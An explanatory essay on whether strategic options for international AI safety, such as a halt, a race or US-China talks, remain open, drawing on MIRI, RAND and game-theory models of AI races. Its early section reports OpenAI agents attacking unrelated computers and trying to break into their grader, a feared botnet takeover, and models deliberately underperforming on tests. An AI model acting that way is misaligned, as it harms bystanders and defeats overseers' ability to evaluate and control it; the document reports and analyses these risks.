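# Whether Strategic Options for International AI Safety Are Still Open

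## The options and what it means for one to be closed

A strategic option is a broad course that states could take to reduce the danger from advanced AI. Governments, companies and research groups have proposed six main ones: a negotiated halt to work on the most capable systems, a lasting lead for one country, deterrence between rivals, talks between the United States and China, international bodies, and separate national rules. They disagree about which are still open. Some think rivalry, especially between the United States and China, has already closed several. Others think the options are still open but will not be for long.

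Few developers are at issue. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026), a student prize essay on US-China relations, counts perhaps two dozen organisations that hold the most capable ("frontier") models and the compute behind them, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the Chinese ones include Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

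### The dangers

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher sort the feared outcomes into four categories. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose main concern is that AI could cause human extinction.

Barnett and Scher worry most about loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. They expect this by default if anyone soon builds superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, because developers understand little of how their systems work and cannot reliably shape the systems' goals. The worry became more concrete in the summer of 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt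 and the damage was small. But Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within six to twelve months a more capable group that behaved no better might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

Misuse can happen even if AI systems follow instructions. For example, terrorists or careless people could use AI to make biological weapons. War between great powers could break out if one state came to believe that a rival's AI would soon undermine its nuclear deterrent or give the rival a decisive strategic advantage. Such an advantage is a technological superiority large enough to let one state impose its will on all others. The remaining danger is a lasting concentration of power, which Barnett and Scher call lock-in. Their example is a stable, global authoritarian regime.

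One country's precautions can reduce these dangers but not remove them. A system that escapes its developers in one country threatens people in all the others, whatever their laws. Misuse also crosses borders, and China Focus stresses the spread of open-weight models, which anyone can run and nobody can recall once their parameters are published. Whether a war starts depends on at least two governments. A government that restrains its own companies may also fear giving the lead to someone less careful.

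This last fear may be exaggerated. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. It concludes that the United States could slow down without losing its lead. Even so, Chinese developers would eventually reach the same capabilities, with only China's precautions in place.

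### Two maps of the options

Two publications set out what states might do. The earlier, a 2024 analysis of global strategies, gives three options. Barnett and Scher list it among the work most similar to their own.

Under cooperative development, national laws and international agreements keep careful developers ahead of careless ones. The careful developers use their lead to build defences, such as better cybersecurity and protection against engineered diseases, and spread them widely before dangerous AI spreads. No single actor ends up in control. Under strategic advantage, the United States or a coalition of allies takes control of its AI companies, in law or in practice, and races to build powerful AI first. It then uses its lead to stop others from building dangerous systems. Under a global moratorium, states agree to stop or slow AI development above some level of capability until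 researchers can show that continuing is safe. They do this mainly by limiting compute and the sale of advanced chips.

The analysts think the best option depends on two unknowns: how hard it is to achieve alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend), and how many years remain before AI can do any economically or scientifically important job that a person can do remotely. If more than twenty years remain, they prefer cooperation no matter how hard alignment is. If very little time remains, they rule cooperation out because the temptation to race or cheat is too strong. Strategic advantage looks better to them when time is short and alignment is easy or moderately hard. If alignment is very hard and time is not long, they think only a moratorium makes sense, because an uncontrollable system would be a loss for everyone, including whoever built it first.

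The analysts' comparison concerns which strategy a state should want. They assumed that each strategy was feasible in principle, and only roughly ranked how easily advocates could get governments to adopt each one, with cooperation easiest, strategic advantage next, and a moratorium hardest. Their comparison therefore doesn't show that any of the three is still open.

MIRI's map has four scenarios. In the one Barnett and Scher favour, "off switch and halt", states first build the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world, and later use them to halt frontier development, perhaps for decades. In a US national project, the American government races to superintelligence and seeks control over AI development everywhere. Light touch leaves most decisions to the companies, which is roughly how MIRI's *Summary* describes the world as of April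 2026. Under threat of sabotage, states keep one another's AI below a dangerous level by threatening to disrupt any project that goes too far. Barnett and Scher rate the four scenarios against the four dangers:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
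| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements by people who want a halt, and the low ratings in the top row assume that the halt holds. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" and "not a complete strategy" among the halt's drawbacks. The "high" ratings for loss of control reflect their pessimism about alignment. A reader who expects alignment to be fairly easy would lower those ratings and then judge the national project mainly on its risks of war and lock-in.

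The maps overlap only in part. MIRI's halt corresponds to the moratorium in the 2024 analysis, and its national project corresponds to strategic advantage. But the 2024 analysis has no separate entry for sabotage, and MIRI's map has none for cooperative development. The closest option on MIRI's map is light touch combined with heavy investment in defensive technology, which Barnett and Scher distrust because they think some weapons, especially biological ones, are much easier to make than to defend against. Neither map has separate entries for US-China talks, the United Nations or national laws, although governments are already using all three.

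### Four tests

An option is open while states could still adopt it and it would still work. It is closed, or foreclosed, once one of those conditions has failed and nobody can restore it in time. Four questions turn this into something that evidence can answer:

- **Effect:** would the option lower the danger if states carried it out?
- **Willingness:** could the states it needs come to prefer it?
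- **Checking:** could each party find out what the others are doing?
- **Time:** could it be in place before the danger arrives?

Even if an option succeeds politically, it can fail to have its intended effect. MIRI argues that if the United States won the race to superintelligence, the AI systems themselves would soon end up with the power.

The willingness question is whether states could come to want an option, even if they don't want it now. Chatham House, the London policy institute, reports that the United States sees no reason to bind its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights (the parameters of a trained model) and training processes. Both positions are serious obstacles, but they reflect policy at one moment and could change.

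The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* recalls, is a useful precedent for checking compliance. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground tests, which other states could not detect from a distance. AI may be closer to the underground case, since a data centre training a new model looks from outside much like one answering ordinary questions. This also affects states' willingness to hold back because, as Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, restraint makes sense for each side only if it is confident enough that the other is also restraining itself.

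Options that involve no agreement also have verification problems. A state that relies on threatening sabotage must detect a rival's project early enough to disrupt it, and one that relies on its lead must be able to measure that lead. MIRI points out that tests of AI models are unreliable, partly because a model may deliberately underperform.

Time is the hardest of the four to apply, because nobody knows the deadline. MIRI thinks the infrastructure for an off switch could take years to build. If Amodei is right about the botnet, the first very costly incident could come within months. Both could be true, in which case an off switch would arrive too late for that incident but possibly in time for something worse.

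### Unlikely, impossible and beyond repair

Much of the argument about whether options are closed confuses the unlikely with the impossible. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* reports a common objection that a pause may be feasible in principle, but there is little hope of sustaining it while the United States and China desperately fear falling behind each other. This objection concerns how likely a pause is to last. A pause would be impossible if no realistic change in what leaders want could make it work, for instance because chips had spread too widely for inspectors to find them all.

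An unlikely option calls for different behaviour from a closed one. A government may still want to prepare for an unlikely option, especially when the preparation is cheap or useful for other reasons. Barnett and Scher concede that there is not enough consensus or political will for a halt, but they ask governments, for now, to preserve the ability to carry one out, which would also help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities. The 2024 analysis ranks a moratorium as the least likely option but keeps it on the list. It notes that similar limits worked in part for nuclear and chemical weapons, better for biological weapons and better still for human cloning, though it says AI differs from those technologies in important ways.

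The odds also depend on what people say about them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that American talk of a race with China misrepresents Chinese priorities and is damaging international cooperation. If so, reports of unwillingness to cooperate are causing some of that unwillingness.

An option can be closed temporarily. Chatham House judges cooperation on AI "near impossible" under present conditions, but expects that a durable system of governance may emerge in response to a crisis, once doing nothing is clearly worse for governments than coordinating. This kind of unwillingness can end quickly, whereas physical changes are mostly irreversible. For example, nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release. MIRI considers control of advanced chips a very promising way to enforce a halt at present, because the supply chain is brittle, but expects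 it to become much less promising if that supply chain expands before governments act.

A crisis could therefore restore governments' will to cooperate after they have lost the means to do so. MIRI also warns that governments cannot count on a smaller disaster happening before an irreparable one.

### Why a race is hard to leave

Some choices close others. The clearest example is a race, in which rivals develop AI faster and less carefully than each would if the other held back. According to the 2024 analysis, a country can move fairly easily from cooperative development to strategic advantage or a moratorium, but moving from strategic advantage to cooperative development or a moratorium is far harder.

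One government can start racing by its own decision, but to stop safely it needs its rivals to stop too. It must ask them after trying to gain a dominant position over them, which gives them good reason to doubt its word. Its own institutions are also an obstacle. Barnett and Scher note that the people who run a national project might have to give up their power for it to join a halt. Racing also uses up time. If the central safety problems take years or decades to solve, a leader only slightly ahead cannot stop for long enough to solve them.

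A moratorium is easier to leave than a race. States could return to cautious development by relaxing the rules, but if chips had kept improving during the moratorium, developers could run new methods on much faster hardware and capabilities might jump. The analysts call this a hardware overhang. They advise unsure governments to start with cooperation, which leaves the most choices for later.

Following that advice can also close options, because if a rival negotiates in bad faith, the cooperating country loses part of its lead and may not win it back. The same analysis concedes that a half-enforced moratorium, one that slows only the most careful developers, could be worse than none. Races are also not always permanent. MIRI cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the START nuclear treaties as precedents for agreements that would slow AI projects. Barnett and Scher even suggest that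 a national project might make a later halt easier in one respect, since only a few large projects would have to stop if development were already concentrated in them. These objections leave a weaker claim, that racing makes cooperation harder to reach by an amount nobody has measured.

### Who says closed, and who says closing

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) is a prominent example of the view that an option has closed. It calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". "Infeasible" concerns the tests of willingness, checking and time, and "undesirable" concerns the test of effect. Amodei argues that a halt is undesirable because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and developers can build AI safely. This judgement applies only to a halt, and Amodei still wants the United States to seek coordination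 with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

Charlie Andrade, writing in China Focus, is among those who think the options are closing. Andrade argues that a rule on AI safety agreed now would bind laboratories, because the two governments still deal with about twenty of them and can summon their heads by name, but that a rule agreed in five years may not. Andrade takes trade policy as a warning, arguing that tariffs and export controls failed because they came after firms had built networks dense enough to get around them. Andrade sees similar networks starting to form in AI, as Chinese laboratories sell access to their models in Southeast Asia and the Middle East and capable open-weight models multiply.

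## When rivals have reason to race: the game models

The usual argument against a halt is that no agreement will last if each state does better by racing whatever the others do, even though every state might be better off if all of them slowed down. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in 2024. He called the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful" because a state that fell months behind might never catch up, so breakout, a secret advance by a state that has promised to halt, would be too tempting. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tries to rebut his argument.

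In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, this situation is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back. Other writers think the AI race is closer to a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. The name comes from two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone.

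The difference matters for whether states could come to want a halt. In a prisoner's dilemma each party to a treaty always has a reason to cheat, whereas in a stag hunt neither party wants to cheat as long as it trusts the other.

### A worked example

Suppose two states each choose whether to race to superintelligence or to pause. If both pause, each gets 4. A state that races alone wins 10 and leaves its rival with 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 5. Racing can also end in catastrophe, with probability 0.2 if one state races and 0.25 if both do. In a catastrophe, each state's payoff is −C, even if it paused.

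A state that races alone therefore expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2C, or 8 − 0.2C, and one that pauses while its rival races expects −0.2C. If both race, each expects 0.75 × 5 − 0.25C. One state's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 4 | −0.2C |
| It races | 8 − 0.2C | 3.75 − 0.25C |

If the rival pauses, pausing is the better reply when 4 is more than 8 − 0.2C, which means C is above 20. If the rival races, pausing is better when −0.2C is more than 3.75 − 0.25C, which means C is above 75. So there are three cases:

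- **C below 20:** a prisoner's dilemma. At C = 10, for example, racing beats pausing by 6 to 4 if the rival pauses, and by 1.25 to −2 if the rival races. Both race and get 1.25, although both could have had 4.
- **C from 20 to 75:** a stag hunt. Pausing is the best reply to a pause, and racing is the best reply to a race. There are two equilibria, pairs of choices from which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone.
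- **C above 75:** pausing is best whatever the rival does.

In the stag hunt, a state's better choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Let C be 40, so that a catastrophe is four times as bad as winning is good, and let p be the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing is worth 4p − 8(1 − p) on average. Racing is worth 0 if the rival pauses and −6.25 if it races, which averages −6.25(1 − p). Pausing is better when 5.75p is more than 1.75, so a state should pause if it thinks the probability that its rival will pause is above about 0.30. This threshold falls quickly as C rises, from 0.71 at C = 25 to 0.09 at C = 60.

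Suppose the only change is that the probability of catastrophe is 0.25 whether one state races or both do, perhaps because a single uncontrolled superintelligence is enough to ruin everyone. If the rival races, pausing is now worth −0.25C and racing 3.75 − 0.25C. Both include the same catastrophe term, so racing is better by 3.75 however large C is, and mutual racing is always an equilibrium.

Mutual pausing is also an equilibrium as long as C is above 14, and a higher C still lowers the trust required. At C = 40, pausing makes sense for a state only if it thinks the probability that its rival will pause is at least about 0.37. At C = 400, the threshold falls to about 0.04. But however large the catastrophe, a state that is certain its rival will race has no reason to pause.

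### Care and information among racers

Real developers can also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) models that choice, and much of the later work builds on it. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams, from 0 to 1.

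A team that cuts safety a little is slightly more likely to win, but also slightly more likely to cause a disaster if it does. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these effects balance at a safety level of µ/(en), where e is the level of enmity and n is the number of teams, or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, maximum enmity and µ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. It rises to 80% with five teams, and falls to zero if the two teams halve their enmity.

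Less expectedly, knowing more about capabilities can make disaster more likely. Suppose two teams again have maximum enmity, but µ is 2, so that skill counts for more and corner-cutting for less. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues then give a chance of disaster of zero if no team knows any capabilities, even its own, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if both teams know everything. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close, which happens more often than both teams being weak.

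This apparent argument against openness between the United States and China depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced that rule with one that leaves room for luck. Their decisiveness parameter sets how much a small advantage in performance improves the odds of winning. At a decisiveness of 1, a state that is ahead by 0.5 wins about 62% of the time, and at 6 it wins about 95%.

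More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety does more to help a state win. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. States compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, and race harder when they learn that they are close. If luck plays a large part in who wins, racing harder gains little, so the calming effect is stronger.

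They also let the loser's carelessness add to the danger, as it would if every test of a risky system could go wrong. Each state is then less cautious, because part of the benefit of its caution comes only when its rival wins, an outcome it cares little about. If the winner and loser contribute equally to the danger and enmity is 0.9, states that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, may make as little as 55% of the safety effort they would make if only the winner's effort affected the danger.

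Emery-Xu and colleagues use historical cases to illustrate the role of information. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and they think he wanted to persuade the United States that it had already lost. The US Air Force came to believe that the Soviet Union was far ahead, but the United States responded by building faster. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 it had built more than 1,000. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and set off no race. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one case for each combination of gap and secrecy, so the cases do not test the theory.

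All this concerns how capable a rival is, but in the worked example a state needs to know whether its rival has actually paused. Inspections that confirm a pause raise p and make a halt easier to keep, while those that show only that the rival is a month behind could make both sides hurry.

### How trust runs down

The missile race also shows some features of the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis wrote about in 1978. According to *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), countries that strengthen their own security often threaten others without meaning to, especially when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. That distinction is hard to make with AI, because a system that finds weaknesses in software can help either to repair them or to exploit them.

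In the worked example with C = 40, suppose a state thinks its rival will pause with probability 0.5, so it plans to pause too. The rival then builds a large data centre for defensive reasons. If the state's estimate falls to 0.25, it will race, and the rival will see this and race too, even though neither has changed its mind about the value of winning or how bad a catastrophe would be.

Talk can have the same effect. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, share Transformer's complaint about race talk and trace the harm to the security dilemma, in which each country takes the other's investment as a sign of aggressive intent. They quote Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, who said when ordering more military use of AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A Chinese official who read this would reasonably think the United States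 less likely to pause. The argument is plausible, but Arbel and Tokson don't measure how much the talk matters compared with chips, spending and military plans.

### Does restraint by one side lower the risk?

The models closest to the worked example differ mainly in the value they give to the number changed at its end. Abraham and colleagues, of the American research organisation RAND, model two countries that each choose between a baseline and an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace people in most or all economic and military work. One country is certain to get there first, and it receives A while the other receives B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c.

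Accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, the game is what the paper calls a coordination game, with the two equilibria of a stag hunt. With A = 10, B = 0 and x = 0.2, the threshold is c = 3. The paper's title mentions only the prisoner's dilemma, but which game results depends on c.

If either country accelerates, both bear the whole of c, so a country whose rival accelerates might as well accelerate too. Mutual acceleration is therefore always an equilibrium, as in the second version of the worked example. Abraham and colleagues mention that c might be higher if both accelerated, and that this would change the game.

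Their second model adds time. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p (not the p of the worked example), and the countries collect interim returns, such as the profits from ordinary AI. Suppose accelerating alone gains a country 2 more than the cost c, so a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries that commit to fixed paths can still both keep to the baseline if its interim returns exceed those from accelerating alone by a large enough margin, which is more than 0.22 a round when p is 0.9 and more than 2 when p is 0.5.

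This supports the idea that a cooperative option can close gradually. As AGI comes nearer, ordinary benefits count for less and the prize counts for more, so keeping to the baseline gets harder. But the condition is demanding from the start, because slower development must bring greater benefits than faster development until AGI arrives. Countries that can punish each other can cooperate under a weaker condition. If each threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does, and AGI is distant enough, cooperation lasts as long as two cautious countries do better in each round than two accelerating ones. The threat is useless if neither can detect the other's acceleration.

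In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, Root (2026) adds accumulating existential risk to a related set of games and concludes that this could create conditions for cooperation.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* has a simpler model in which neither side gains or loses if nobody builds superintelligence. The model assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good, and that catastrophe is equally likely whether one side builds or both do. If one side pauses, the other does best to pause too when the chance of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss in a catastrophe. That threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

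The commentator Hunter Ash argued that mutual restraint makes no sense unless the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%", because a state that stops has nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly succeeds. In this model, 50% is the threshold only if catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good. The disadvantage of pausing while a rival races doesn't affect whether pausing is the best response to a rival that pauses, but it affects how much trust a state needs before it pauses.

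The post notes that Amodei and Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, have put the chance of AI takeover at 10% or more. If they also think takeover is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, they should see the race as a stag hunt. The obstacles to a halt would then be mistrust and the difficulty of verification, rather than a wish to race. But both men run companies, and governments may hold other estimates. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues more generally that going fast is not clearly good for the racer, even on selfish grounds.

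In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), one side's restraint does reduce the risk. A state either races, which brings a 15% chance of losing control of its AI if it wins, or pauses, which removes that chance but slows the state down. Only the winner's choice affects safety. If two equal states both race, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If one races and the other pauses, the paper's formulas give about 12%, because the cautious state sometimes wins anyway. This is the same pattern as 0.25 and 0.2 in the worked example.

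They then vary the cost of losing control, the size of the winner's advantage, the gap between the states and the uncertainty about the technology. The results fall into four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, a stag hunt, it is stable for both to pause or for both to race. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

The boundaries between the worlds follow from the formulas of Roussel and colleagues. In a winner-take-all race between equal states with low uncertainty, the result is Preemption if the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, Trust if it is 1.6 to 8.9 times that value, and Safe Harmony if it is higher. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is less attractive to states that don't know whether it will help them win.

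The results change again if one state is ahead by slightly more than a racer gains on a state that pauses. With low uncertainty, the leader pauses even against a racing rival once the cost is above about 1.4, but the laggard keeps racing until the cost reaches about 3.6. Above that, both pause. Such a lead makes mutual pausing secure at a much lower cost than parity does, but between about 1.4 and 3.6 only the leader pauses. The laggard's hostility also matters. In the model of risky technology races in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile uses the risky technology only if it catches up.

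Roussel and colleagues think the world is moving towards conditions in which a moratorium serves each state's interest, because the perceived harm from losing control is rising. They point to open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed. This is weak evidence of how much harm leaders assume when they make decisions, since a government gives up almost nothing by signing a declaration. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2025 for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

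### After the race has begun

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the most pessimistic result. In its model, two players compete to deploy AGI. The first to deploy invests I and, if the system is safe, gets most of its value V. Let π be the probability that the system is safe, S the follower's share of V, and D each player's loss in a catastrophe. The leader's expected payoff is (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is SπV − (1 − π)D.

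A player prefers to lead when the leader's payoff exceeds the follower's. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs and cancels, leaving the condition V > I/((1 − 2S)π). The damage from a catastrophe, D, therefore doesn't affect whether a player prefers to lead. If I = 10, π = 0.8 and S = 0, players deploy once AGI is worth more than 12.5, whether D is 100 or 100,000.

Deployment is worth it to the leader in absolute terms only above a higher threshold of V, which is 37.5 when D is 100 and 62.5 when D is 200. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region" because players in it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. The region grows with the size of the catastrophe.

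In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that doesn't strike normally survives, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait. In Tan's race, a country that waits still suffers the catastrophe.

The cancellation depends on assuming that the rival will deploy. Tan says this explicitly, and explains that Abraham and colleagues model the time before the race begins, while Tan's model starts with the race under way. In terms of the worked example, Tan looks only at the column in which the rival races, and gives both its cells the same risk of catastrophe.

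The comparison between leading and following omits the left-hand column, in which both players hold back. Yet Tan assumes elsewhere in the model that time spent on safety research makes AGI safer, so if both waited, the risk would fall for both. The model is therefore good evidence about two states that already believe they cannot stop each other, but it doesn't show that they could not have agreed earlier, or that an agreement they could verify would fail.

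Tan uses the cancellation to argue that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", will not slow the race unless it leads governments to change the rewards. This conflicts with Chatham House's expectation that a crisis may lead to durable governance. Both could be right in different circumstances. If the worked example starts as a prisoner's dilemma with C = 15, an accident that raises leaders' estimate of C to 40 makes mutual pausing stable. If each leader is already sure the other will race, the accident may not change what either does.

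It could even speed up deployment. If each player thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's, D no longer cancels, and a worse catastrophe becomes a stronger reason to deploy first. With the numbers above and a ten-point difference in perceived safety, a catastrophe of 100 lowers the deployment threshold from 12.5 to zero. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman.

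Two remedies follow from the algebra. One is to make the leader post a large sum before deploying and forfeit it if the system lacks an independent safety certificate. The sum that produces the best result for the two players together is 2D, which Tan concedes is more than anyone could pay if D is the loss from global ruin. The other remedy is to guarantee the loser a share of AGI's value. With D = 100 and the same numbers, a 40% share would move the threshold to the level that is best for the two players together.

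Monitoring helps while the rival is far from AGI, because the leader then has time to wait. Near the end of the race, it can cause a lagging rival to sprint when it sees that the leader is about to win. Tan therefore wants monitoring combined with prize-sharing.

### What holding back means

The models also differ in what they count as cooperation, which is easy to overlook when advocates cite them for or against a halt:

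| Model | If everyone holds back | If only one side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The first AI still arrives, with full safety | The risk falls if the careful team wins |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | The technology still arrives, with full safety | The risk falls, mainly if the careful state wins |
| Abraham and colleagues | AGI still arrives, without the shared cost | The whole shared cost remains |
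| Roussel and colleagues | The winner builds superintelligence safely | The risk falls if the pausing state wins |
| Tan | Not in the model's deployment decision | The whole risk remains |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* | Nobody builds superintelligence | The whole risk remains |

Only the last of these describes a halt in the strict sense. The others compare careful development with careless development, and somebody gets the prize either way, so their favourable results support an agreement to go slowly and carefully more directly than an agreement to stop. Stopping has an added drawback, because both sides give up or postpone the prize, and an added benefit if careful development is not safe enough.

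### How much is winning worth?

In every model, states have more reason to race when the winner gets more and the loser gets less. Suppose that in the worked example a state that races alone gets 7 instead of 10, the loser gets 3 instead of 0, and each still expects 5 if both race. The game then stops being a prisoner's dilemma at C = 8 instead of 20, and pausing is best whatever the rival does once C is above 27 instead of 75. At C = 40, the game changes from a stag hunt to one in which both states pause. One of the main disputes is therefore whether superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage.

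In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give the winner of a race a decisive military advantage, and try to show that racing is still a mistake. They say this advantage requires a sudden jump in military capability, because rivals could match gradual gains with their own projects or attack the leader's project before it finished. Superintelligence must also be able to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons is not at the winner's mercy.

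If both conditions hold, they argue, racing endangers the state that does it in three ways. Rivals might attack the project, unless they didn't understand its importance, didn't know about it, or thought they could win the race themselves. Loss of control is most likely during the same sudden jump that makes the advantage decisive, and any system strong enough to defeat a great power's military could also defeat its owner's. Even a controlled superintelligence would give whoever commanded it enough power to end democratic government at home.

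Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed states that mainly want to survive face the trust dilemma, in which they would rather restrain themselves together than race, and would race only if they expected others to. In their argument, the prize and the danger grow together, so raising the prize in the worked example without also raising C would be a mistake.

The argument is strong against someone who wants to race because winning is decisive, but weaker against someone who expects a large but not decisive advantage. A state might hope for several years of military and economic superiority without expecting to disarm anyone, and rivals might not think preventing this is worth a war. Katzke and Futerman also assume that states seek security rather than dominance, so a government that valued supremacy for its own sake could still have reason to race.

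Others doubt that the prize is decisive. *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, challenged the assumption, and Dung later worked with Roussel and colleagues, whose model lets the winner's advantage vary from nothing to everything. Law professors Arbel and Tokson argue in detail that AI competition has no finish line. They say that a lead in weapons has usually been temporary, and that it could be made permanent only by conquering the rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation.

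Arbel and Tokson also argue that knowledge leaks. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. They concede that some leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. Those leads depended on factories and on skills that are hard to write down, whereas AI methods spread through papers, paid access to models and staff who change jobs.

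Arbel and Tokson think nuclear deterrence would probably survive as well, because many Chinese, American and Russian nuclear systems are not connected to networks that an AI could attack. The most serious objection is that an AI good enough to improve itself would pull further ahead every month, a process called recursive self-improvement. They answer that returns to research usually diminish and that the need for chips, factories and electricity would slow growth.

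This is a reason for doubt but not a refutation. People on both sides did most of the research when rivals responded quickly to o1, so that episode is weak evidence about a leader whose AI does the research much faster than a follower's. The case for a decisive advantage is also incomplete, because it requires a leap that is large, comes before rivals react, and defeats nuclear forces built to survive an attack. Nobody has shown that superintelligence would do all of this, or that it could not.

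Even if there is no decisive prize, governments could still race because they believe there is one. Abraham and colleagues add that coming second might even be an advantage if followers can copy the leader's work cheaply, and that this would change the game they analyse.

### What the models cannot show

The models show which assumptions lead to racing, but nobody can measure the quantities needed to determine which assumptions hold. In the worked example, if a lone racer causes a catastrophe with probability 0.2, pausing becomes the best choice whatever the rival does at C = 75. If that probability is 0.24, the threshold rises to C = 375. No survey or experiment can distinguish 0.20 from 0.24. Roussel and colleagues take their 15% from surveys of researchers and acknowledge that it is very uncertain.

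Most of the models also assume that both states have the same beliefs about the danger. If American leaders think C is 10 and Chinese leaders think it is 40, the United States races whatever China does, and China races in reply. Chinese leaders would see a stag hunt and American leaders a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement would then have to start with evidence about the danger that both governments accept.

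Treating each state as one person hides the pressures within it. Roussel and colleagues note that a governing party facing an election may prefer short-term gains that hurt the country later. Companies can lobby for the race. A reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that getting superintelligence soon might keep an individual leader from dying of old age. Such a leader could want to race even when the country as a whole should not.

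Even a convincing stag hunt model shows only that a halt could serve each side's interest once both expect it. It doesn't explain how they would come to expect it, so it can't predict which equilibrium they will reach. These models also don't cover whether inspectors could detect a hidden project or how long they would need. A government could accept every payoff in the stag hunt and still race because it can't find out what its rival is doing.

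## A negotiated halt: two draft agreements

Two groups have each described in detail an agreement that governments could sign if they wanted a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a complete draft treaty with commentary by four MIRI researchers. The other proposal, Plan A, is part of *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The project, headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, became known for *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario in which an unchecked race ends in extinction or a permanent concentration of power.

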